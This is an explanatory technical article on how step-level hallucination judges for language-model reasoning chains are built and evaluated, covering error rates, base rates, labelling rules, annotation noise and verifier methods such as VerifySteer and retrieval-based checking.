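# How step-level hallucination judges are built and how their errors affect detection

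## What a step judgment is and why it is only partial evidence

A step-level hallucination judge checks one step of a language model's written reasoning for false or unsupported content and returns a verdict or score, called a step judgment. A detector uses these judgments to determine whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. The judge may be a second language model that reads the text, a scorer trained for the task, or a small classifier that works on the first model's internal activations.

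A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the question and everything the model has already written. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or chain, and divide it into steps numbered 1 to T. The step boundaries are a matter of convention. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), for example, treat each sentence as one step in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A mistake can carry forward through a chain because later steps build on earlier ones. A later step can also correct the mistake.

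The word "hallucination" has meant several things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, and much recent work uses it for fluent text that is false about the world. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination under one meaning and not another. Suppose a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who grades summaries might call that a hallucination, while someone who grades general knowledge might not. Before anyone can say whether a judge's verdicts are right, they need to fix what counts as true, what the model could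 see, and which source prevails when two conflict.

Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, and label a claim "unknown" if the reference cannot settle it. Lu and colleagues count any step that introduces "incorrect or unsupported information". This broader definition suits reasoning, where a step may assume something without grounds and be right by luck.

### Judging a step and judging the reasoning so far

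In an invented example, a model is asked how many full decades passed between the openings of the Suez Canal and the Panama Canal, and it responds with a chain of eight steps. The true dates are 1869 and 1914, so the answer is four.

| Step | Text | The step itself | The reasoning so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question asks for the full decades between two openings. | sound | sound |
| 2 | The Panama Canal opened in 1914. | sound | sound |
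| 3 | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| 4 | 1914 − 1859 = 55. | sound | hallucinated |
| 5 | Fifty-five years contain five full decades. | sound | hallucinated |
| 6 | Correction: digging began in 1859, but the canal opened in 1869. | sound | sound |
| 7 | 1914 − 1869 = 45. | sound | sound |
| 8 | Forty-five years contain four full decades, so the answer is four. | sound | sound |

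The two right-hand columns differ at steps 4 and 5. The arithmetic in those steps is correct and neither adds a new falsehood, but both rely on the wrong date from step 3. The last column records the prefix state, which is whether the chain from its beginning through the current step (the prefix) rests on an uncorrected hallucination. Some annotation rules would mark steps 4 and 5 themselves as hallucinated because they inherit the wrong date. The table follows the narrower wording of Lu and colleagues, under which a step is hallucinated if it introduces the bad content.

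Real chains take this shape too. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, a model must say when the person who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identifies Descartes, but at step 15 it turns to his birthplace, which is irrelevant to the question, and spends several steps inventing Dutch connections and a town. At step 22 it returns to the dates, and it ends with the right answer, 1596 to 1650. It recovers mostly by dropping the subject of his birthplace. The scheme in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows for this, because a step counts as repairing the reasoning if it either resolves an earlier error or supersedes it.

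Definitions in the literature do not settle what a judge should return at step 4 of the canal chain. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical treatment of learned verifiers, assumes that a checker can assess each step locally, given the problem and the steps before it, but its definition lets the verifier output anything once an earlier step is faulty. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the step is correct given that all the previous ones are. That condition is false at step 4, so the score describes a hypothetical case in which the earlier steps were correct. Both definitions work well for finding the first error in a chain, but they are less help between an error and its correction, where a detector most needs to know what a verdict means.

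Whether the chain will end in a correct answer is a separate question from whether a step is sound or whether the reasoning so far is sound. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimate the chance of eventual success as the chain unfolds, separately from the correctness of any step. At step 4 of the canal chain, the step is sound and the final answer will be right, even though the reasoning so far is unsound.

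### A hidden state and an unreliable instrument

Lu and colleagues turn the difference between the two columns into a formal model. At each step t there is a hidden variable, the prefix state, equal to 1 if the reasoning so far has entered a hallucinated state and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes this variable directly. What a detector has is a step score, an estimate of the probability that the current step shows hallucination. They write the model's internal representation after a step as the previous representation plus a change:

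h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t+1)

The step score is what they call a "local and potentially noisy observation" of whether the latest update, u(t+1), departs from valid reasoning. It does not directly estimate the state that all the updates together have produced; they compute a separate prefix score for that.

For the canal chain, the prefix states are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Gan and colleagues call a switch from a valid state to an invalid one a break and the reverse a repair, so step 3 is a break and step 6 is a repair. Their framework also makes explicit that a chain can reach a correct answer despite an error in the middle, so a correct answer does not show that every step before it was correct.

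Inferring something unseen from indirect evidence is an old idea in statistics. For example, a person who hears only what a friend in a distant town did each day can infer the weather there. The standard formal version is the hidden Markov model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cover in a chapter of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. In this model, an unseen state may change from one moment to the next with certain probabilities, and at each moment it produces an observation that is informative but fallible.

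Step judgments fit this picture imperfectly. In the textbook model, each reading depends on the current state, whereas a step judgment concerns what has just changed. It is more like a reading from a door sensor that registers only people coming in. The sensor sometimes fires in the wind and sometimes misses a visitor. Even when it works, no signal means only that nobody is entering now. Somebody who came in an hour ago may still be in the room, and the sensor won't register when they leave.

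The textbook model also assumes that, once the state is known, the errors in successive readings are unrelated. Song and colleagues, who track reasoning with a two-state model of this type, warn that their observations are cumulative and strongly correlated from one prefix to the next. They therefore call their model misspecified and use it for monitoring, without claiming that it describes how the text was generated.

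### Measuring the instrument

Two error rates describe a judge that answers yes or no. The step false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound steps it flags, and the step miss rate, m, is the share of hallucinated steps it fails to flag. The invented example judge has f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, so its recall, the share of hallucinated steps it catches, is 1 − m = 0.8.

The meaning of these terms depends on which case a paper counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct answer as positive, so its "sensitivity" is 1 − f and its "specificity" is 1 − m. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) does the same, so its "false-positive rate" is the miss rate m.

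Neither f nor m gives the chance that a flagged step really is hallucinated. That quantity is precision, and it also depends on the base rate b, the share of steps that really are hallucinated:

precision = (1 − m)b / ((1 − m)b + f(1 − b))

The table below shows the example judge's results on 8,000 steps at three base rates. The middle row uses the canal chain's rate of one hallucinated step in eight.

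| Base rate | Hallucinated steps | Hallucinated and flagged | Sound but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,200 | 2,560 | 480 | 84% |
| 12.5% | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 53% |
| 2% | 160 | 128 | 784 | 14% |

The judge is the same in every row. When hallucinations are rare, most of its flags are wrong because there are so many sound steps it could flag by mistake.

The raw share of flagged steps is misleading for the same reason. At a base rate of 2%, the judge flags 912 of the 8,000 steps, or 11.4%, nearly six times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a content moderation paper, gives the relative error for rare content as roughly f/b − (m + f), where f is the false alarm rate, m the miss rate and b the base rate. For the example judge, this is 5 − 0.3 = 4.7, an overstatement of 470%, nearly all of it from false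 alarms. By the formula in Lee and colleagues, false alarms and misses cancel when b = f/(f + m), which is one third for this judge. At higher base rates, the flagged share understates the true share.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a judge when hallucinations are rare. If 2% of steps are hallucinated, the example judge is right on 89.8% of steps, while a judge that never flags anything is right on 98%. Choi and colleagues therefore look at the discrimination gap, which is the rate at which a judge accepts correct items minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. The gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the example judge and zero for the judge that never flags anything.

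Many judges return a score instead of a verdict, and f and m then depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Performance across thresholds is usually summarized by the AUC, which is the probability that a random hallucinated step scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. A yes-or-no judge also has an AUC. Given one hallucinated step and one sound step, the example judge flags only the hallucinated one in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs and gives both the same verdict in another 26%, so its AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. The AUC is useful for comparing judges because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but for the same reason it can't predict what fraction of flags will be correct. With the same AUC of 0.85, the example judge has a precision of 84% in the top row of the table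 and 14% in the bottom row.

The error rates also determine how much one judgment should change the estimated chance that a step is hallucinated. A flag from the example judge multiplies the odds of hallucination by (1 − m)/f = 8. If one step in eight is hallucinated, a flag raises the odds from 1:7 to 8:7, which is the 53% probability in the table. A step that passes still has about a 3% chance of being hallucinated.

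### Three sources of noise

The judge itself is one source of noise. On the canal chain, it might pass step 3 because 1859 really is a date in the history of the Suez Canal, or flag step 6 because that step contradicts an earlier one. The rates f and m measure how often the judge makes such mistakes on average, but not whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated on the same kind of step. The judge may also repeat a mistake when asked about the same step again.

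Estimating f and m requires comparing judgments with reference step labels from people or a stronger model, and those labels also contain mistakes. Choi and colleagues point out that error rates measured against imperfect labels describe agreement with the annotator, which can differ a good deal from agreement with the truth. Suppose that, in the middle row of the table, the annotator catches every hallucination but also marks 5% of the sound steps as hallucinated. The annotator then labels 1,350 steps as hallucinated, 350 of which are sound. If the example judge errs independently of the annotator, it flags 800 of the 1,000 real hallucinations and 35 of the 350 sound steps, so its measured miss rate is 38% instead of 20%. If the judge and annotator tend to make the same mistakes, the judge can look better than it is.

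Lu and colleagues' material, which was labelled by a language model, probably contains one such wrong label. In a puzzle about five golfers, the reasoning model writes at step 12 that Ana cannot finish below Mya if Mya finishes second-to-last. In fact she can, by finishing last. The mistake is described in the accompanying commentary as a critical error, but the step is labelled "sound". Anyone scoring a judge against that label would count a flag at step 12 as a false alarm.

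The remaining source of error is that a single judgment covers only one step, which would be a problem even with a flawless judge and flawless labels. On the canal chain, such a judge returns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A detector that treated each verdict as applying to all the reasoning so far would catch the hallucinated state at step 3 but miss it at steps 4 and 5. A detector that kept the flag on for all later steps would be right at steps 4 and 5 but wrong at steps 6, 7 and 8, because step 6 corrects the error. The verdicts alone cannot show which detector is right, because the judge would also have returned 0 for step 6 if that step had carried on from the wrong date and converted 55 years into 660 months.

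## Deciding what counts as a hallucinated step

The canal chain came with labels, but anyone building a judge has to produce them for thousands of real chains. They must first decide where each step ends and how to label a step that relies on an earlier mistake. Both decisions change a judge's measured error rates, even when the judge stays the same.

### Where a step begins and ends

Lu and colleagues split chains into sentences, which is easy to do and gives 18 to 32 steps per chain on average. Splitting at blank lines is also common, but models differ in how they lay out text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem when building *PROCESSBENCH*, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the earliest error. Some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so the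 researchers removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) also objected to splitting at blank lines and trained their reasoning model to mark its own steps.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, also uses a language model to split the reasoning into steps. Its instructions specify 5 to 12 steps for most chains and discourage steps shorter than about 80 characters. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that use tools, counts each message from the agent as one step, including any tool call in it. It also uses a third label, "neutral", for steps such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. A yes-or-no judge has to label those steps as either hallucinated or not.

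If we divide the canal chain into three paragraphs (steps 1–2, 3–5 and 6–8), one paragraph in three contains a hallucination, compared with one sentence in eight. If the example judge kept its error rates, this change alone would raise its precision from 53% to 80%. Its error rates would probably change, though, since a mistake is harder to spot in a longer passage. And if the second paragraph also included step 6, it would contain both the wrong date and its correction, and neither "sound" nor "hallucinated" would describe it well.

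### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Suppose the example judge reads 1,000 copies of the canal chain. It flags step 3 in 800 of them and each of the other seven steps in 100. The table scores these 1,500 flags under four labelling rules. A 1 means hallucinated, a 0 means sound and a dash means no label.

| Rule | Labels for steps 1 to 8 | Share hallucinated | Measured miss rate | Measured precision |
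|---|---|---|---|---|
| New errors only | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 12.5% | 20% | 53% |
| All steps resting on an error | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 37.5% | 67% | 67% |
| First error only | 0 0 1 – – – – – | 33% of labelled steps | 20% | 80% |
| Everything from the first error on | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 75% | 78% | 87% |

The measured false-alarm rate is 10% in every row, but the miss rate ranges from 20% to 78%. Published miss rates are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same labeling rule.

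Labelling only new errors matches the wording of Lu and colleagues' definition, but their labels do not always follow it. In the Descartes chain, the model correctly concludes at step 21 that his birthplace is in France. The step is still labelled as hallucinated, apparently because it follows six steps of confusion and invention.

Fan and colleagues label every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. Yang and colleagues use a similar rule for mathematics, where the error ends when the model either corrects it explicitly or starts a new, error-free approach. On the canal chain, labeling by dependence gives the same labels as the prefix state, but the two methods can differ. If the model had written "a decade is ten years" between steps 4 and 5, that sentence would count as sound because it doesn't depend on anything false,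 but the reasoning so far would still count as hallucinated.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) classifies inherited mistakes separately, as "accumulation errors". The method identifies the earlier steps that each step uses as premises, checks the step by itself, and then checks whether any premise was wrong. This takes more work, but it distinguishes a step that introduces a mistake from one that only inherits it.

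Zhao and colleagues take a middle course. They count a later step as wrong if it introduces a new error, uses an earlier error as a factual premise, or actively reinforces the wrong line of reasoning. A step that merely restates or organizes earlier steps counts as correct. They also give an inherited error the same type as the original. If one step reports a dog bark that isn't on the recording and a later step picks an answer because of it, the later step is also classed as a mistake about what is on the recording, not as a logical error. Under these rules, steps 4 and 5 of the canal chain are hallucinated because both calculate with the wrong date.

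Their instructions to the annotating models add the condition that a false claim counts as an error only if it appears in the final answer or if a later step relies on it "in the chain that derives the final answer". This wording makes step 3 of the canal chain hard to classify. Step 4 relies on it, but the calculation that produces the answer starts afresh at step 6, so on a strict reading the chain contains no hallucinated step. On the same reading, nothing in the Descartes detour would count as an error, because his birthplace plays no part in the dates. The condition makes sense for judging whether a finished answer rests on a mistake. It is much less useful for a detector that runs while the model is still reasoning, because nobody yet knows which claims later steps will use.

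ProcessBench avoids the problem by requiring only the position of the earliest error, or a statement that there is none. Zheng and colleagues leave later steps unlabelled because they consider the correctness of steps like 4 and 5 of the canal chain debatable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes everything after the first error from its dataset. On the canal chain, either convention leaves five of the eight steps without a label, including the correction. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to test whether a judge wrongly flags corrections or detects a second, unrelated mistake.

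The bottom row of the table follows *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which labels prefixes instead of steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so none of them can be labeled sound. This suits reasoning that never backtracks, but many current models do backtrack.

Yang and colleagues tested how process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each reasoning step, handle self-corrected mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions that ended in the right answer, one with no errors and one in which the model that wrote the solution made mistakes and then fixed them. The best of three PRMs recognized 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The other two fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drops to training data that ignores corrections, but the comparison doesn't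 isolate that cause, since self-corrected solutions may be harder to follow in other ways.

### How Lu and colleagues labelled 200,000 steps

Lu and colleagues label both the step and the prefix state, and allow the prefix state to recover. They had three small open models write chains for questions from existing collections of multi-hop questions and difficult reasoning tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the chains in two stages.

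In the first stage, Claude decides whether the chain's final answer is correct by comparing it with the reference answer by meaning, so that "5.0" matches "five". In the second, Claude is given that decision in its instructions and labels every step and every prefix. If the answer was wrong, Claude must find where the reasoning departed from the facts and label the last prefix state as hallucinated. If the answer was right, it must check whether the chain corrected any mistakes and returned to sound reasoning.

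An automatic check then looks for contradictions. The last prefix state must be hallucinated if the answer is wrong and sound if the answer is right, and the check discards any chain that breaks this rule. It also compares each change in the prefix state with the label of the step where the change happens.

| Change in prefix state | Step label | Name |
|---|---|---|
| hallucinated to sound | sound | valid recovery |
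| hallucinated to sound | hallucinated | anomalous recovery |
| sound to hallucinated | hallucinated | valid degradation |
| sound to hallucinated | sound | spurious degradation |

In an anomalous recovery, the reasoning is marked as repaired at a step that introduces a new mistake, and in a spurious degradation, it is marked as going wrong at a correct step. Lu and colleagues discard a chain for either reason only when the contradiction is severe, which typically means that the prefix state had stayed the same for at least five steps before changing. Less severe contradictions remain in the data.

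Finally, human experts reviewed a random 5% of the chains that had passed. They looked for wrong step labels, especially in steps involving calculation or complex inference, and checked whether each recovery contained a real correction or a lucky guess. Their judgments matched Claude's labels more than 96% of the time.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,400 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
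| Usable chains (approx.) | 2,500 | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| Wrong final answers | 73.47% | 66.63% | 48.33% |
| Steps | 58,619 | 53,728 | 89,918 |
| Hallucinated steps | 38.80% | 36.04% | 13.74% |
| Hallucinated prefixes | 58.96% | 50.73% | 27.64% |

The gap between the last two rows is the minimum share of steps that are sound but sit inside hallucinated reasoning, as steps 4 and 5 do in the canal chain. At least 20% of Llama's steps are of this kind, and at least 14% of each of the other two models' steps. Because the base rates differ, the example judge would have a precision of 84% on Llama's steps, 82% on Qwen's and 56% on DeepSeek's.

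All three models are small, and they got about half to three quarters of the questions wrong. A stronger model answering easier questions would probably hallucinate much less often, which would lower the same judge's precision.

### Labels tied to the answer

When Claude annotates a chain, telling it the outcome prevents some obviously inconsistent labels, such as marking every prefix sound when the final answer is wrong. It also helps Claude find mistakes that are easy to overlook. But it makes the labels depend on the answer as well as the reasoning.

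Suppose the canal question had been whether more than three full decades separated the two openings, and the model had stopped after calculating from the wrong date, 1859. The true gap of 45 years and the mistaken gap of 55 both give "yes", so the answer is right even though the model never corrects the date. Lu and colleagues' rules have no category for this chain. Either Claude records a recovery that never happened, or the check discards the chain. The check would not catch the false recovery, because a return to the sound state requires only a step labelled sound, and a correct piece of arithmetic qualifies. The experts look for a real correction, but they see only one chain in twenty.

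Such cases may be common on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with the right final answer, experts found an erroneous step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. ProcessBench marks only the first error, so these figures include mistakes that the model later corrected, and the share of right answers that still rested on a mistake is lower. The figures also come from mathematics, so the rate for Lu and colleagues' questions may differ.

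Other benchmarks show annotators the answer but don't require the labels to agree with it. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts reference solutions because the experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Zhao and colleagues also provide the correct answer, but tell annotators not to use it to justify step labels.

When labels depend on the final answer, a judge can also score well by using cues from the answer instead of assessing the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) replaced the final answer of each chain with the correct one, or deleted the steps that announced an answer, and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. A detector that assesses the reasoning should still work after either change. Across four benchmarks and five models, the AUC of several detectors shifted substantially, which suggests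 that they had relied on cues from the answer. In Lu and colleagues' data, the label for the last prefix is just whether the answer is correct, so a detector could score well at that point without assessing the reasoning. The problem is more direct with Monte Carlo estimation, which labels a step by how often new continuations from it reach the right answer.

### How far people agree

Lu and colleagues' 96% covers only the chains that passed the check. About a quarter of Llama's questions and a fifth of DeepSeek's did not yield a usable chain, and ambiguous cases were probably overrepresented among them. The figure also measures how often experts agreed with Claude, not with each other, when reviewing labels Claude had already assigned.

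Seeing a verdict can change a person's judgment. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people judge 106 trajectories of a web-browsing agent, first by themselves and then after reading an automatic verifier's verdict and reasons. Their agreement with the verifier on whether the agent had achieved the goal rose from a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.39 to 0.63, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, such as one annotator's failure to notice a cheaper car in the search results. But the increase means that reviewing existing labels is not a substitute for independent labelling.

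The same study found that people agree less about process than about outcome. Before they saw the verifier's output, two annotators agreed with κ = 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the goal. Their κ was 0.45 for a yes-or-no judgment of whether it had carried out the task well, and 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues derived that verdict from detailed scores. The annotators judged whole trajectories, so these figures are only indirect evidence about step labels.

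ProcessBench provides more direct evidence. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training examined each solution, and more experts joined if they disagreed. The table gives the share of retained solutions on which the first three agreed.

| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
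| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts find it much easier to agree that a solution has no errors than to agree on where the first error occurs. The agreement figures overstate how often experts agree, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three out of five experts could agree. When those solutions are included, the first three experts were unanimous on fewer than half.

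Fan and colleagues report higher agreement for steps taken by tool-using agents, at 89.1% with κ = 0.767. Their annotators could see labels from three language models. The final human labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying, but seeing the same labels may still have biased them in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues found agreement above 95% on the positions of errors, but they measured it on 200 easy chains, where two language models had already agreed on every label.

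### What label noise does to a judge's score

If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, a judge with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a flawless judge scores 1 − e. With 10% of labels wrong, it scores 90%, and the example judge's measured accuracy on the canal chain falls from 89% to 81%. Differences between judges that score near this limit mean little, because a judge can lose points by being right when the label is wrong.

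Label errors distort a judge's measured miss rate more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 4% of the labels on DeepSeek's steps are wrong, and that sound and hallucinated steps are equally likely to be mislabeled. In 10,000 steps, 1,374 are labeled hallucinated, but about 358 of those are actually sound. A flawless judge would pass all 358 and appear to have a miss rate of 26%. On Llama's steps, where hallucinations are more common, the same 4% error rate would give it an apparent miss rate of only 6%. Agreement of 96% can therefore still leave a judge's miss rate quite uncertain.

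These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the test labels. A judge trained on Claude's labels may learn Claude's mistakes too, and can then score above 1 − e if the test labels also come from Claude.

Wrong labels can also shift the apparent start of a hallucination and so distort the measured detection delay. In the golf puzzle, the false claim comes at step 12, but Claude's labels mark the prefix state as sound until step 24. A detector that first raised the alarm at step 24 would be twelve steps late but would appear to have no delay.

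## Judges that read the text of a step

The simplest judge is a language model given a written instruction, or prompt, to decide whether a step is right. It needs no further training and works without access to the internals of the model that wrote the chain. Its error rates depend heavily on the rest of the prompt and the kind of answer requested.

### What to put in the prompt

| Given besides the step | Cost | Errors it invites |
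|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One short call per step | Misses mistakes that only the context reveals; relies on the judge's memory for facts |
| The prefix | Calls that grow longer with the chain | Accepts steps that follow from an earlier mistake; may reject a correction |
| The whole chain | One long call | The same, and later steps give hints that a live detector would not have |
| A reference answer | Someone must already know the answer | Passes bad steps that happen to lead to the right answer |
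| Retrieved documents | A search for each claim | Treats a failed search as evidence against the claim |

On the canal chain, a judge that reads only the prefix may take the 1859 date as given. It would then accept that the openings were 55 years apart, and it might flag step 6 for contradicting step 3. Step 3 is easier to judge with the whole chain, because step 6 states the mistake. Using the whole chain is fine for auditing finished chains, but it overstates how well the judge would work while the model is still reasoning.

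*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these inputs using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. One of its test sets, ClaimTrees, consists of artificial chains that derive one symbol from another by listed rules. One chain derives the symbol SG using a rule that isn't on the list, then derives C6 from SG using a listed rule. When the judge was given all the earlier steps, it rejected the step that used the unlisted rule but fully accepted the step from SG to C6. It did the same when it read the whole chain at once.

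Giving the judge only the listed rules and the starting fact fixed that mistake, but the judge then rejected a sound step five rules away from the starting fact, probably because it had to reconstruct the whole derivation itself.

### Turning the response into a score

The prompt can ask for a verdict on every step or only for the position of the first error. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt for ProcessBench asks only for the position, with −1 meaning no error. One call then covers the whole chain, but the response gives no verdict on the steps after the first error.

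A judge can label all the steps in one response or label them one at a time. A single response takes less computation, but You and colleagues found that the judge sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, tried both methods on chains in which they had made about half the steps false, so guessing would get about 50% of the labels right. When labelling one step at a time, the judge also received its own earlier labels. With the small model Qwen3-4B, this method raised the share of correct labels from 59% to 69% on logic puzzles but lowered it from 62% to 54% on school mathematics.

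The prompt should also state the labelling rule. One prompt for competition mathematics tells the judge to count a paragraph as incorrect if it "is based on errors from previous paragraphs". This rule makes no difference if the judge names only the first error. If the judge labels every step, any mismatch between its rule and the one used for the reference labels will look like a judging error.

A yes-or-no verdict converts directly to 1 or 0. For finer scores, You and colleagues had the judge choose from seven phrases and assigned a number to each: "Very Likely" became 1.0, "Likely" 0.8, "Somewhat Likely" 0.6, "Neutral" 0.5, and so on down to 0 for "Very Unlikely". These numbers are a convention, and the share of "Likely" steps that are sound may not be 80%, so they used labelled examples to choose the threshold for flagging a step. Another option is to ask the judge several times and use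 the share of positive verdicts as the score.

### Generative verifiers and strictness

A generative verifier writes out a check of each step before giving its verdict. Writing the check lets the model redo a calculation, and people can inspect what it wrote. But the check can be superficial, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* when they examined Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench.

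Some errors were false acceptances, where the verifier passed a faulty step. In one solution, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59, but the verifier repeated the working without recalculating and accepted the step. Other errors were false rejections, where the verifier failed a sound step. In one case, it judged the result correct but rejected the step for using a decimal approximation of √8. Zhou and colleagues use the term "strictness" for a verifier's general tendency to accept or reject steps.

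These checks read like justifications for a verdict the verifier had already reached. If so, there should be some trace of the verdict before the check begins. Zhou and colleagues looked for it in the verifier's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, at the paragraph break just before each check. They ran the verifier 16 times on each of 500 faulty solutions and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the correct step. They then calculated a "strict" direction:

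strict direction = average state before correct rejections − average state before false acceptances

They calculated a "lenient" direction from correct solutions in the same way, subtracting the average state before false rejections from the average state before correct acceptances.

Adding a multiple of either direction at every paragraph break changed the verdicts. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the strict direction reduced the number of faulty solutions accepted as correct by up to 33%, and the lenient direction reduced the number of correct solutions rejected by up to 57%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. These changes are good evidence that the model's state before a check influences the verdict. The written check may still be useful, since with the strict direction the verifier redid the calculation above and found x + 59.

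Steering every solution in the same direction works much like moving a threshold, because a stricter verifier finds more errors but also rejects more correct solutions. Prompting the verifier to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible" can have a similar effect. With this prompt, Qwen3-1.7B located the first error in 22.2% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems, up from 17.9%, but accepted only 76.7% of correct solutions, down from 96.4%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both measures on MATH with the same prompt, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

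Zhou and colleagues' method, VerifySteer, chooses a direction for each solution:

1. A small classifier reads the verifier's hidden states for the problem and its solution, and estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct.
2. If the probability is low, VerifySteer selects the strict direction. If it is high, the two-way version selects the lenient direction. In between, it does nothing.
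3. As the verifier writes, VerifySteer adds the selected direction only at paragraph breaks where the hidden state does not already point that way.

Zhou and colleagues measure performance on ProcessBench with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier locates the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. The two-way version of VerifySteer raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 with the critical prompt to 72.3. A majority vote over four checks reached 72.2 but used about four times as much computation. Some of VerifySteer's gain may come from tuning, because Zhou and colleagues chose the layers partly by results on one of ProcessBench's four subsets and adjusted the steering strength between subsets.

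Hard2Verify, which uses problems from recent mathematics competitions, is much harder:

| Verifier and method | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, strict prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, majority of eight checks | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, two-way VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
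| FARE-20B, its own prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B, two-way VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

With Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer located the first error slightly more often than the majority vote, but it accepted far fewer correct solutions. Its F1 is still higher because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of the two numbers. Someone who wanted few false alarms would prefer the vote. The improvement is clearer with FARE-20B, which its developers had already trained for verification, because VerifySteer both located more first errors and accepted more correct solutions. It still failed to locate the first error in 63% of faulty solutions.

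### Checking facts against retrieved evidence

Careful reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. If a verifier has learned the wrong opening date for the Suez Canal, it may accept step 3 no matter how strict it is. Giving the verifier documents to compare with the step reduces its dependence on memory.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a verifier to check each step against supplied passages before the model writes the next one. Every step must state one relation between two things, such as "the Suez Canal opened in 1869", and the passages must support it. If they don't, the verifier explains the problem and suggests a correction. Across five models and three sets of questions that require combining several facts, average answer accuracy rose from 76.7% without checking to 85.6% with the verifier. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%.

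The external verifier was a version of Qwen3-8B that Kwon and colleagues had trained on examples of valid and invalid steps. It raised accuracy from 80.6% to 86.3% when checking the original Qwen3-8B, whereas the untrained model's checks of its own work lowered accuracy to 77.5%. Training probably accounts for much of the difference, so these results don't show that a judge must be a different model from the one it checks.

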